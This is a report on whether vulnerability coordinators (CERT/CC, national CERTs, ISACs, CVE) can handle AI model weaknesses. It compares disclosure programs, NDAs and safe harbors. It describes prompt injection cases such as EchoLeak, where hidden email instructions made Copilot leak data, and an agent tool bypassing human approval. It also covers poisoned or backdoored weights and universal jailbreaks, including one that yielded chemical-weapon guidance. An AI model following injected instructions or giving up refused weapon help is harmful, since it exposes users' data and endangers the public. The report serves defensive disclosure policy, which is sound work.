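# Whether information sharing centers and CERTs can handle vulnerabilities in AI models

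## What ISACs and CERTs do, and what a weakness in a model is

Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) and computer emergency response teams (CERTs) help others deal with threats to their computer systems. An ISAC circulates warnings among the companies and public bodies of one sector, such as water supply or banking. A CERT usually serves a whole country. Some CERTs also coordinate software repairs. They take a report from whoever found the fault, tell the company that makes the product, and settle when to publish the details. These arrangements developed around ordinary programs, in which an engineer can normally find the faulty lines and correct them.

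AI models can also fail when someone finds a prompt that gets help the developer trained them to refuse, such as help with making a weapon. If one such prompt gets past the safeguards of models from several companies, can the institutions that handle software bugs deal with it?

### CERT/CC and the national CERTs

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. It is not tied to one industry and works with whichever vendors a report concerns. The US Department of Defense funds the institute, according to *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the website where CERT/CC posts its findings.

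CERT/CC cannot make a vendor answer its messages or fix a vulnerability, but it can publish. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC by default makes a vulnerability public 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It argues that a shorter limit would gain little because large companies already find 45 days hard to meet. It also argues that without the prospect of publication, finders often feel they have to go public themselves to pressure the vendor to act.

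A national CERT does similar work for one country, often alongside wider duties such as responding to attacks. CISA fills the role in the United States and JPCERT/CC in Japan, while Britain, the Netherlands and Ireland each have a National Cyber Security Centre. Governments pay for most of this work. CISA wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners. The guide describes national teams as intermediaries that can receive reports on a vendor's behalf, assess them and manage cases that involve many companies.

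They have little authority over private vendors. CISA can issue binding directives to US federal civilian agencies, and one of these requires the agencies to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. Software companies receive only recommendations. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and requires suppliers to have such a policy.

### ISACs

The ISAC came a decade after CERT/CC. On May 22, 1998, President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which authorized each critical infrastructure sector to set up its own center, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight — What Is an ISAC?*. NSTAC, a committee that advised the president on telecommunications, described the planned center as a private body that would gather reports of threats, vulnerabilities and intrusions, analyze and sanitize them, and pass them on to industry.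 Sanitizing matters because a bank will rarely tell its competitors about a recent break-in unless someone first removes its name. The first ISAC opened in 1999, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. The centers formed the National Council of ISACs in 2003 to work together, and it now has 28 member organizations.

Much of the daily work is picking out the alerts that matter to members. In WaterISAC's *CISA ICS Advisories, Additional Alerts, Updates, and Bulletins* (2026), for instance, staff relayed seventeen CISA advisories on industrial equipment and marked which products energy or water utilities use. A small utility with one person in charge of computers could not easily do that sorting itself.

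Members govern the ISACs and, in most cases, fund them through fees. For more than twenty years the exception was MS-ISAC, the center for American state and local governments, which offered free membership because the federal government subsidized it. The Department of Homeland Security cancelled the subsidy in 2025, and MS-ISAC began to charge. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that membership fell from 18,574 on the day the funding ended to 5,618 by the middle of June 2026. Some of those who left had run out of budget, and CISA, which might have filled the gap, has shrunk sharply under the Trump administration. Any plan to send warnings about AI models through an ISAC has this problem too, because the warnings reach paying members, and the organizations that most need outside help may not be among them.

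An ISAC cannot order a member to install a patch or a vendor to write one, and it depends on companies being willing to share information. In the United States, they are willing partly because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them legal protection when they share threat data under its terms. Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that three dozen business groups urged Congress to renew the act for another ten years before it expired in December 2026. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a separate AI-ISAC. IT-ISAC opposed the idea in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, arguing that it would duplicate existing work.

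### One software bug, from finder to alert

SimpleHelp is a program that technicians use to control other people's computers remotely. Organizations can set it to accept logins through an outside identity service, which vouches for each technician with a digitally signed token. In 2026 Zach Hanley of the security firm Horizon3.ai found that SimpleHelp's server accepted these tokens without checking the signature. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore forge a token, log in as a technician and take over every machine the server managed.

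A finder in Hanley's position can report to the vendor directly or through a coordinator. This case apparently did not go through CERT/CC. If it had, the center's analysts would first have tried to verify the report and then decided whether to take the case. They turn away some valid reports, and CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* gives low severity and lack of time as reasons. When they accept a case, they forward the report to the vendor and begin planning publication. Before publication, they may also tell trusted experts, other vendors and infrastructure operators who are at risk or can help with the solution.

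The embargo is the period between the report of a fault and its publication. It gives the vendor time to finish a fix before attackers learn of the fault. CERT/CC shortens the embargo if attackers are already using the fault, and lengthens it if the fix requires changing a technical standard that many products share. CISA and its partners point out that a long embargo has risks, because an attacker may find the same fault independently and every extra participant might leak it.

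The SimpleHelp fault also has an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalog that gives each software vulnerability a unique identifier so that a vendor in one country and a hospital in another can be sure they mean the same fault. Organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers, and vendors often do this for their own products. In this case, the security company VulnCheck reserved CVE-2026-48558 on May 21 and published the full entry, *SimpleHelp Authentication Bypass via Missing OIDC JWT Signature Verification* (2026), on June 12. The entry classifies the mistake as a failure to verify a cryptographic signature and lists the affected versions as 5.5.0 up to but not including 5.5.16, and early releases of version 6.0.

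It also carries a severity score from CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which turns the answers to a fixed set of questions into a number from 0 to 10. The questions include whether the attacker can work over a network, whether the attack needs a password or a victim who clicks on something, and how badly it damages the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. SimpleHelp's fault scored 10.0 under version 3.1 and 9.5 under version 4.0, which adds a question about whether the attack depends on a particular setup. This attack does, because the outside login service has to be switched on.

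The fault became public on May 26, and SimpleHelp fixed it in versions 5.5.16 and 6.0 RC2. *A Vulnerability in SimpleHelp Could Allow for Authentication Bypass* (2026), which MS-ISAC issued on June 16, rated the risk to governments and businesses as high and told members to update, though MS-ISAC knew of no attacks. NCSC Ireland issued an advisory, *SimpleHelp Authentication Bypass Critical Vulnerability* (2026), a day later. By July 1 attackers were using the fault to install two previously unknown families of malware. WaterISAC's *Vulnerability Notification* (2026) urged water utilities to upgrade at once and to check whether any contractor ran SimpleHelp for them. It told those that could not upgrade immediately to restrict technician logins to approved network addresses. The next day WaterISAC included the fault in its *Weekly Vulnerabilities to Prioritize* (2026), which gives each entry's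 CVE identifier and CVSS score.

The alert went to water utilities five weeks after the fault became public, and attackers had already exploited it. But every organization that passed on the warning could give the same short instruction, to install version 5.5.16 or the corrected 6.0 release, and following it removed the fault.

### Where a model's behavior comes from

A large language model consists of a fairly small program and a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, not by hand. Training starts from roughly random values and has the model repeatedly predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Further training on sample conversations and scored answers adjusts the same weights to make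 the model more likely to follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

A model's refusal is a tendency spread across the same weights that let it translate a letter or write code, so no line in a file tells it to refuse. The tendency usually holds well for requests like those in training and less well for unusual ones. Most products also choose each word of an answer partly at random, so the model may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next.

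Developers therefore add other safeguards. Safety classifiers, which are smaller, separate AI systems, check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Developers also monitor accounts for patterns of use over days or weeks that suggest a harmful purpose. The deployer, the company that builds the model into a product, may add its own instructions and restrictions. A prompt that works against the bare model can fail against the finished product, and the reverse can happen if the deployer has left out a protection. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who describe a reporting system in *FLARE-AI*, that to fix a flaw they need to know the model's name and version and the product through which the finder reached it.

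### Four kinds of report

People who say they have found a vulnerability in an AI system may mean quite different things.

Some weaknesses reported in AI models are coding errors in the software around the model. On July 30, 2026, CERT/CC published six of these in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on a server. The worst would let an outsider run commands on the server, and another would let an outsider copy the model's weights. All six received CVE identifiers. Handling such errors doesn't require a new institution, but the case shows how little a coordinator can enforce. CERT/CC had tried and failed to coordinate with the maintainers, and no patch existed, so it published the flaws with advice on limiting the damage, such as keeping the server away from untrusted networks.

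In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. The victim is usually the user. For example, one malicious email might cause an assistant that sorts a user's mail to forward private documents to the attacker. Part of the problem is product design, because the deployer decides whether the assistant can send documents at all. The rest is in the model, which receives the user's requests and the attacker's text as a single stream and has learned to tell them apart only imperfectly.

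A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The attacker is the user, who wants the forbidden answer, and any victim is someone else. The attacker does not need to break into a server or steal data, which is one reason specialists dispute whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Some flaws also carry over from one company's models to another's, and these are the hardest to report. Longpre and colleagues observe that companies and databases do not by default pass on the reports they receive, so the finder has to notify each affected developer separately.

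Weights are poisoned or backdoored when someone tampers with a model or its training data. The model may behave normally in every test and misbehave only when a particular phrase or circumstance occurs. A malicious model file is easily confused with this, but it is a coding problem. In CVE-2026-5760, another SGLang fault that CERT/CC published, an attacker could build a model file that made the server run the attacker's commands, and fixing SGLang would stop the attack. When the bad behavior is in the weights, the server is working correctly, so fixing its code would not remove the behavior.

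A model weakness lets someone make a model behave against its developer's policy or its user's interest, and it comes from what the model has learned rather than from a coding error. Prompt injection, jailbreaks and poisoned weights are all model weaknesses.

### What the software route takes for granted

CERT/CC ran into the difficulty with classifiers, an older kind of AI that sorts inputs such as images into categories. It published a note warning that an attacker can make any classifier trained by gradient descent misjudge an input by altering the input in the right way. The web edition of *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes how CERT/CC's staff puzzled over whom to tell. The inventors of gradient descent had not put it into anyone's product, and a new research paper from them would not fix anything. The companies that had used it were the right ones to contact,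 but CERT/CC had no way to identify them all. Its staff concluded that the usual approach, which treats the vendor as best placed to fix the problem, may suit some AI faults badly.

SimpleHelp's fault never raised such questions, because it met five assumptions that a model weakness may break:

1. There is an identifiable defect that an engineer can point to.
2. The faulty behavior is repeatable, so that the same steps produce it each time.
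3. Someone can draw up a list of the affected products and versions.
4. The vendor can write a patch that removes the defect.
5. Each affected product has a user who can install the patch.

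## Receiving a report: the channels open to someone who finds a weakness

Zach Hanley, who found the SimpleHelp fault, had an obvious place to report it, because one company made the program and could repair it. Someone who finds a jailbreak can try several places, most of which exist for other purposes. The model's developer may have a security program that doesn't accept jailbreak reports, a bounty open only to a small group of approved testers, and a safety mailbox. Outside the company, the finder can try CERT/CC, public databases of AI failures, an independent bounty and social media.

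### Reporting to the developer

A company that wants outsiders to report security holes can set up a vulnerability disclosure program, which lays down rules for such reports, or a bug bounty, which also pays for them. Large AI developers often run theirs through HackerOne or Bugcrowd, two companies that host these programs and help sort the reports. The programs mainly cover faults in servers, accounts and code.

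Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes reports of jailbreaks separately from reports of server faults. Its bug bounty terms, posted on May 7, 2026, exclude jailbreaks and harmful content. Anthropic asks finders to email those to a separate address, with enough detail to reproduce the problem. Someone who reports a server fault can expect an acknowledgement within three business days and occasional updates. It is unclear from the terms whether someone who reports a jailbreak can expect the same.

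Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks, but only from testers it has approved. In August 2024 it invited people with jailbreaking experience to apply to a bounty program. In a later round it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system, inviting people from the earlier round first. It wanted jailbreaks that could help someone misuse knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI also runs a CBRN bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who test models themselves, give the fullest criticism of these programs in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They say a finder must be accepted into the program, sign a nondisclosure agreement and submit the jailbreak to graders whose criteria the finder cannot see.

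Anthropic's channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks is much more open than its channel for those involving CBRN weapons. It followed the US government's decision in 2026 to shut down access to a new model, Claude Fable 5, days after launch because of an alleged jailbreak. Once the model was available again, Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and published a draft scale for grading them. The program pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a nondisclosure agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure explains the greater openness more than any difference in risk does.

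Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty. It sorts prompt attacks into four categories, accepts reports of three, and sends complaints about content elsewhere. Google says that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who typed it, and that complete prevention may be impossible. It has also argued that these problems need long-term work across several disciplines, which a disclosure program would not provide, and that buttons inside its products are a better way to report them.

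Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tools available to users. A user can mark an answer with a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form about illegal content. Neither route had space to describe the method behind a jailbreak, and neither guaranteed a response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that repairs must take so long, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right about the repairs, its engineers would still need a way to receive the details of a serious jailbreak.

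Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their security programs, and SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a safety mailbox. OpenAI has a security form on Bugcrowd and a separate form where any user can report content that breaks its policies.

### Reporting to someone else

CERT/CC takes reports about any company's products, and its analysts handle a report about an AI model much as they would have handled one about SimpleHelp. But the finder has to present a jailbreak as a vulnerability, and CERT/CC can decline the case.

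The public databases mostly serve people who study failures after the fact. The AI Incident Database collects harms that have already appeared in the news. AVID (the AI Vulnerability Database) and AIAAIC, a repository that independent researchers maintain, also take reports about any company's systems. All three can publish reports, but none has a process for coordinating with affected developers, so someone who finds a jailbreak that still works would do better to report it elsewhere.

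Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty program for flaws in generative AI, coordinates with developers. During the Fable 5 episode, 0DIN announced it already held eleven jailbreaks that worked on the model. Someone who finds a weakness can also report it to a government. In the same episode, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic believed someone had shared the finding with the government, and it had reviewed a report it took to be the source.

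Many finders post their jailbreaks on social media. This reaches every developer at once, but also everyone who wants answers the models are meant to refuse. It can also be hard to tell whether a posted jailbreak is real. A finder known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he described as a bypass of Fable 5, and Anthropic rejected the strongest claims, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. The public evidence did not settle whether those claims were true.

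### How many companies have a channel

Outside the best-known developers, many companies offer no public way to report a weakness. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched bounty platforms and company websites for the disclosure policies of 264 sellers of AI products, taken from the market lists of Gartner, a research firm. They found no public channel at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI problems in their policies.

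The results differ widely by type of company. Of the companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel, compared with 8% of those that provide models. About half of the model providers mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The 36% average is therefore a poor guide to the few developers whose models could do the most harm.

Some companies that have a reporting channel don't accept reports of jailbreaks. Of the eleven companies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three treated them as eligible. Ten of the fourteen that took a position on prompt injection accepted reports of it, as did nine of the ten that took a position on model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model by studying its answers. The authors think so many companies accept reports of model extraction because it threatens their own intellectual property.

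Piao and colleagues found that companies gave several reasons in their policies for excluding AI problems. Eight required a demonstrable impact on security, and seven regarded the behavior as expected. Five, including Meta, objected that finders could not reproduce the problems reliably. Two, including OpenAI, said they could not patch the problems directly. The study covers policies only up to August 2025, before Anthropic opened its cyber program. Piao and colleagues also matched 320 entries in the AI Incident Database to companies in their sample. Most of these publicly reported incidents concerned content safety, which the policies often exclude.

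### What the forms ask for

A finder who knows where to go may still have to fill in several quite different forms. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing or proposed reporting channels from developers, security organizations and AI databases. They recorded which systems each channel covers, what information it collects and whether its operator shares reports. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including nine who worked for AI developers, two for CERT/CC and one for CISA.

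Only three of the 12 systems let a finder stay anonymous. Eight had a process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organizations, and nine had a route to publication. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. The table gives the field counts for eight of the forms, recorded between July 2025 and January 2026.

| Form | Whose systems it covers | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
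|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security (Bugcrowd) | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, security (HackerOne) | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google, AI bounty | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI, content | OpenAI's | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone's | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Anyone's | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, security incidents | Anyone's | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
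| MITRE ATLAS, attacks on AI | Anyone's | 15 | 53 | No |

CERT/CC's form requires about three times as many answers as OpenAI's security form, but it lets the finder report a weakness in any developer's product without giving their own name. By the authors' count, it covers only slightly more kinds of information, 13 to OpenAI's 11, and the difference may be partly because OpenAI does not need to ask who made the product. Of the 12 systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's collect information on whether the finder has already published the weakness or is about to, although the people who handle reports told the authors that they need this to decide what to deal with first.

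No reporting form suited everyone consulted. Finders wanted few questions and warned that a long form would put people off. Developers wanted the details they need for a repair and the finder's location, which can determine which law applies. Most forms collect the model's name and, at most, offer a free-text box for the rest. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC.

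Some evidence is illegal to send. If a model produces sexual images of children, the finder may commit a crime by keeping a copy or attaching it to a report. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave finders guidance on this.

### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that finders don't have to write a separate report for each organization. The finder fills in one form, and the tool can send the resulting report to several organizations. Two members of the team work at CERT, and one works at Google.

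The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the process stops and the finder is directed to the proper authorities. The other two answers sort the remaining reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. A jailbreak that has not yet caused harm would presumably count as a vulnerability. The finder then sees only the questions relevant to the report's type. Six fields are compulsory, and a thorough report can use up to 30.

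At the end, the tool puts the answers into a standard file that other organizations' software can read. It also uses them to suggest recipients. If the finder has named a model, the list includes its developer. For a security vulnerability, the tool also suggests CERT/CC and puts the report in the format CERT/CC uses. For harms that have already happened, it suggests an incident database. The finder chooses where to send the report, or can download the file and send nothing. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its own servers, which limits what an attacker could steal from it.

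Several organizations have promised to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. Those that worked on its design include CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face (which hosts open models), the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. FLARE-AI sends reports for other recipients to their official email addresses. The tool saves the finder work, but it cannot ensure that anyone reads the report.

There is little evidence yet of how well the tool works. The authors watched security researchers use early versions to report flaws they had already found, then fixed the confusing terms and missing options this revealed. They left for later research whether the tool brings in more reports or speeds up their handling. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who date the release to July 2026, call the tool early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part. Neither paper gives the number of reports sent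 since the release.

### Nondisclosure agreements

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract to keep information secret. The secrecy required by the bounty NDAs may never end, whereas the embargo in coordinated disclosure normally does. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak outside the program without its express consent, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

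This matters most for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that neither agreement clearly lets a finder warn a second developer. On the same reading, a finder who has signed one would need the first company's permission to report the jailbreak to CERT/CC, so the coordinator best placed to notify everyone might never hear of it.

Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) may also keep capable people away. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, most commenters on the technology forum Hacker News were critical, and one with a close interest in the subject thought an NDA was too much to ask. A forum thread can't show how many good testers stayed out, but the objection is old in software security. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organization what is wrong with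 it.

Developers have a good reason for some secrecy, since the usual case for an embargo applies to a working jailbreak too. The model's answers can also be dangerous, because working instructions for a weapon remain usable after the jailbreak is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let finders describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the weakness or a reasonable period has passed. Finders could also tell governments and any other affected developer. This looks like a sensible compromise, though someone would still have to judge how much a general description gives away.

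For ordinary security faults, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* requires finders to wait for written notice before they tell the public or a third party, but the company promises never to stop them from reporting similar faults in other companies' services. In an older program, closed in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) asked finders to send a separate report to every affected AI company. Its current bounty terms refer finders to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines but set no deadline of their own for giving permission, whereas CERT/CC publishes after 45 days by default.

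### Reports that go unanswered

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

In a more recent complaint, a researcher says that Anthropic does not answer emails about a jailbreak that still works, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from December 5. In July, the researcher and collaborators from CERT at the Software Engineering Institute had described several ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's chatbots. If this one person's account is accurate, even working with CERT staff was not enough to get a reply.

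Gleave has better access than most finders because he runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. Finders without such contacts often do not know which team to report a jailbreak to.

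Companies may have a legal motive for not answering reports. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew about the danger, and someone who later suffers harm could use that record to argue negligence. Legal scholars warned as early as 2024 that this could discourage developers from documenting risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. Although the testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability in general, it does not show that any company has ignored a jailbreak report for that reason. Reports would also go unanswered if the mailbox were understaffed.

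Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to accept jailbreak reports year-round and an independent clearinghouse to eventually receive them. Companies already make firmer promises about other faults. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mention AI include a timetable for responses, compared with 31% of those that don't.

### Legal protection for finders

Testing a model's safeguards usually means asking for things that the developer's usage policy forbids, so a finder who reports a jailbreak also admits to breaking that policy. Many security programs address this with a safe harbor, a promise that the company will not take legal action against people who look for faults in good faith and follow its terms.

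Such promises are more common in disclosure policies that mention AI. Piao and colleagues found them in 67% of those policies and in 18% of the others, or roughly one in five of the 264 companies overall. Compliance rules are often vague too. Of the policies that do not mention AI, only 9% named a specific law, and others told finders to obey all applicable laws.

Anthropic promises not to pursue a finder who has made a good-faith effort to research and disclose vulnerabilities under its policy, but it keeps the "sole determination" of who qualifies. The policy also puts jailbreaks out of scope, so a finder who emails one to the address Anthropic provides can't be certain that the promise applies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see the same doubt wherever a security program excludes jailbreaks.

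A safe harbor also binds only the company that offers it, so someone who tests the same jailbreak on models from four companies needs a safe harbor from each. None of those companies can promise that a prosecutor won't bring charges. US copyright rules contain limited exemptions for security research on protected systems. Longpre and colleagues consider wider protection for good-faith finders essential and acknowledge that a better reporting form does not settle who is liable for what.

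### What a developer needs before it opens a program

More channels would not help much if developers could not deal with the reports. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, addressed this problem in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. They considered a bounty for safeguard bypasses and a disclosure program without rewards, drawing partly on AISI's work judging a public contest to break AI agents.

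Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* summarizes the advice that developers should begin with ordinary security. A company first needs mature ways of managing security and handling disclosures, or it may mishandle the bypasses that people report. The advice builds on NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit*, which says a company should have a dedicated address or web form, preferably a secure form, that outsiders can find easily, so that reports reach someone who can help fix the fault.

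A company should test its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting the public to report others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Otherwise outsiders will spend their time reporting what its staff could have found. The company should define the scope clearly enough that participants know what counts as success. Each report should have a unique identifier and be easy to copy and share, so that staff can track it and reproduce what it describes.

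The NCSC and AISI broadly welcomed the bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic, but warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work. The security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted expected near-duplicates to add to this work, because many people may send the same jailbreak with slightly different wording. Software that looks for exact matches would miss these, so the researchers suggested comparing reports by meaning. The two agencies left open how public such programs should be, what rewards they should offer and how organizations could work together on attacks that carry over from one model to another.

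## Deciding whether the report describes a vulnerability

A security team that receives a report first decides whether it is in scope, meaning that it describes a kind of problem the team handles. The SimpleHelp fault was easy to judge because an outsider should never be able to log in as a technician. When a report is about an AI model, the finder and the developer may disagree about whether it is in scope. If the developer's view that it is out of scope prevails, possibly nobody will work on it.

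### The CVE definition and the four kinds of report

Many security teams use the definition of the CVE Program, which runs the catalog of vulnerability identifiers. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Confidentiality means that data stays secret, integrity means that nobody alters it without permission, and availability means that the system keeps running. The second half of the definition refers to conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". It is unclear whether this widens the first half or restates it, and the answer matters a great deal for jailbreaks.

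Coding errors in the software around a model easily meet the definition, as the SGLang faults did. In *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality*, the security company Expel says it tracks 50 CVE entries associated with Claude. The top three are faults in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and users can remove them by updating it.

Poisoned weights may qualify for an identifier. The rules allow one for a product that someone has modified to make it malicious, but not for general-purpose malicious code. On that reading, a popular open model that an intruder had retrained to respond to a hidden trigger could receive an identifier, but a model that a criminal built from scratch to write scams could not.

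Prompt injection qualifies if it leads to a leak or an unauthorized action. A jailbreak usually does neither.

### EchoLeak and an ordinary jailbreak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using its user's email and documents. In the EchoLeak attack, an outsider could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later read that email while answering a question, it could pass private data to the attacker without the user clicking on anything. The weakness has the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a CVSS score of 9.3, according to *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a post on the software blog tianpan.co.

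EchoLeak fits the definition closely. Copilot is a product, the attacker had no right to the data, and the leak harmed confidentiality. An analyst can see this without knowing why the model followed the attacker's instructions.

Other prompt injections have received identifiers for similar reasons. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw that could let an attacker extract private issues (internal work items) from the software development platform GitLab. The flaw affected versions from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, and some later releases. A 2026 entry in the vulnerability database GCVE covers a set of Amazon tools for AI agents. A crafted prompt could bypass human approval and run code on the agent's computer. Amazon told users to upgrade to version 0.8.5. Both entries list a product and corrected versions, much as SimpleHelp's did.

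Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot and gets instructions for making a chemical weapon. The user has not seen anyone else's files or altered any records, and the service is still running. If an analyst called this a failure of integrity because the model did not behave as its developer intended, every wrong answer would count as one too, and the term would no longer help sort reports.

The remaining question is whether the jailbreak violates a security policy. It violates the developer's policy against helping with weapons, but whether that is a *security* policy is debatable. A rule about who may read a file clearly is one, and a rule against writing insults probably is not. A rule against explaining how to break into a power station is somewhere between them.

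### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

One side of the dispute judges a report only by its outcome. As Piao and colleagues put the argument, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. An analyst who takes this view can use the existing rules without settling what is special about AI. Companies already seem to sort reports roughly this way. In the policies Piao and colleagues studied, vulnerabilities defined by a security goal were in scope 91% of the time, compared with 45% for harmful output and 17% for hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact.

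*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, by the chipmaker NVIDIA, makes the fullest case against giving identifiers to models. NVIDIA compares a model to a database that an attacker manipulates through a badly written website. The database answers queries as designed, and the fault belongs to the website that passed the attacker's text along. NVIDIA would therefore assign any identifier to the application around the model. It asks whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violated a security property, and whether the problem is so specific to that model that an identifier would help users fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost every case. Its one possible exception is deliberate poisoning, because the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can track.

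The argument works well for EchoLeak, where the identifier belongs to Copilot rather than to the model inside it. It is weaker for jailbreaks, because a particular jailbreak can be fairly specific and fixable. It may work on one version of a model and fail on the next after the developer updates a classifier. An entry that said only that a model can be jailbroken would help nobody, since all models can be. NVIDIA's second question also counts against jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, although these most need a shared name.

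Others argue that learned behavior needs its own category. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out that people expect models to make mistakes. If a spam filter misses one email, reporting it is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may only call for new training data. An easy way to get any email past the filter is worth reporting. Some failures are unacceptable even once, but an analyst often needs to know how frequently a model fails, which isn't part of the CVE definition. Many of the failures that matter to the public, such as bias against a group of people, also don't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability.

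Even if a developer's usage policy is a security policy, another CVE rule counts against treating jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. Under this rule, the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability. This seems to cover safety classifiers, which always miss something. The rule has exceptions for a detection technique that is fundamentally ineffective and for a specific vulnerability in its implementation. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak could try to argue that either exception applies.

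Older cases involving machine learning differed in whether they received a CVE identifier. Cattell and colleagues describe a weakness in Proofpoint's email filter that let an attacker build a working copy of its model. The weakness was assigned CVE-2019-20634. The security firm Skylight Cyber found a way around Cylance's malware detector, and CERT/CC published a note about it, but it got no CVE identifier. The difference may be partly due to Proofpoint's filter leaking information, which is closer to a breach of confidentiality. The Cylance case shows that a CERT can take on a problem that has no identifier.

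*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, calls jailbreaks the AI equivalent of vulnerability exploitation. If that is right, a jailbreak corresponds to the attacker's tool, and the weakness is that the model doesn't refuse reliably. CVE identifiers go to vulnerabilities rather than to the tools that exploit them, so even someone who takes jailbreaks very seriously could agree that jailbreaks don't belong in the CVE catalog, though that person would still need another place to record them.

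### What the CVE Program has decided

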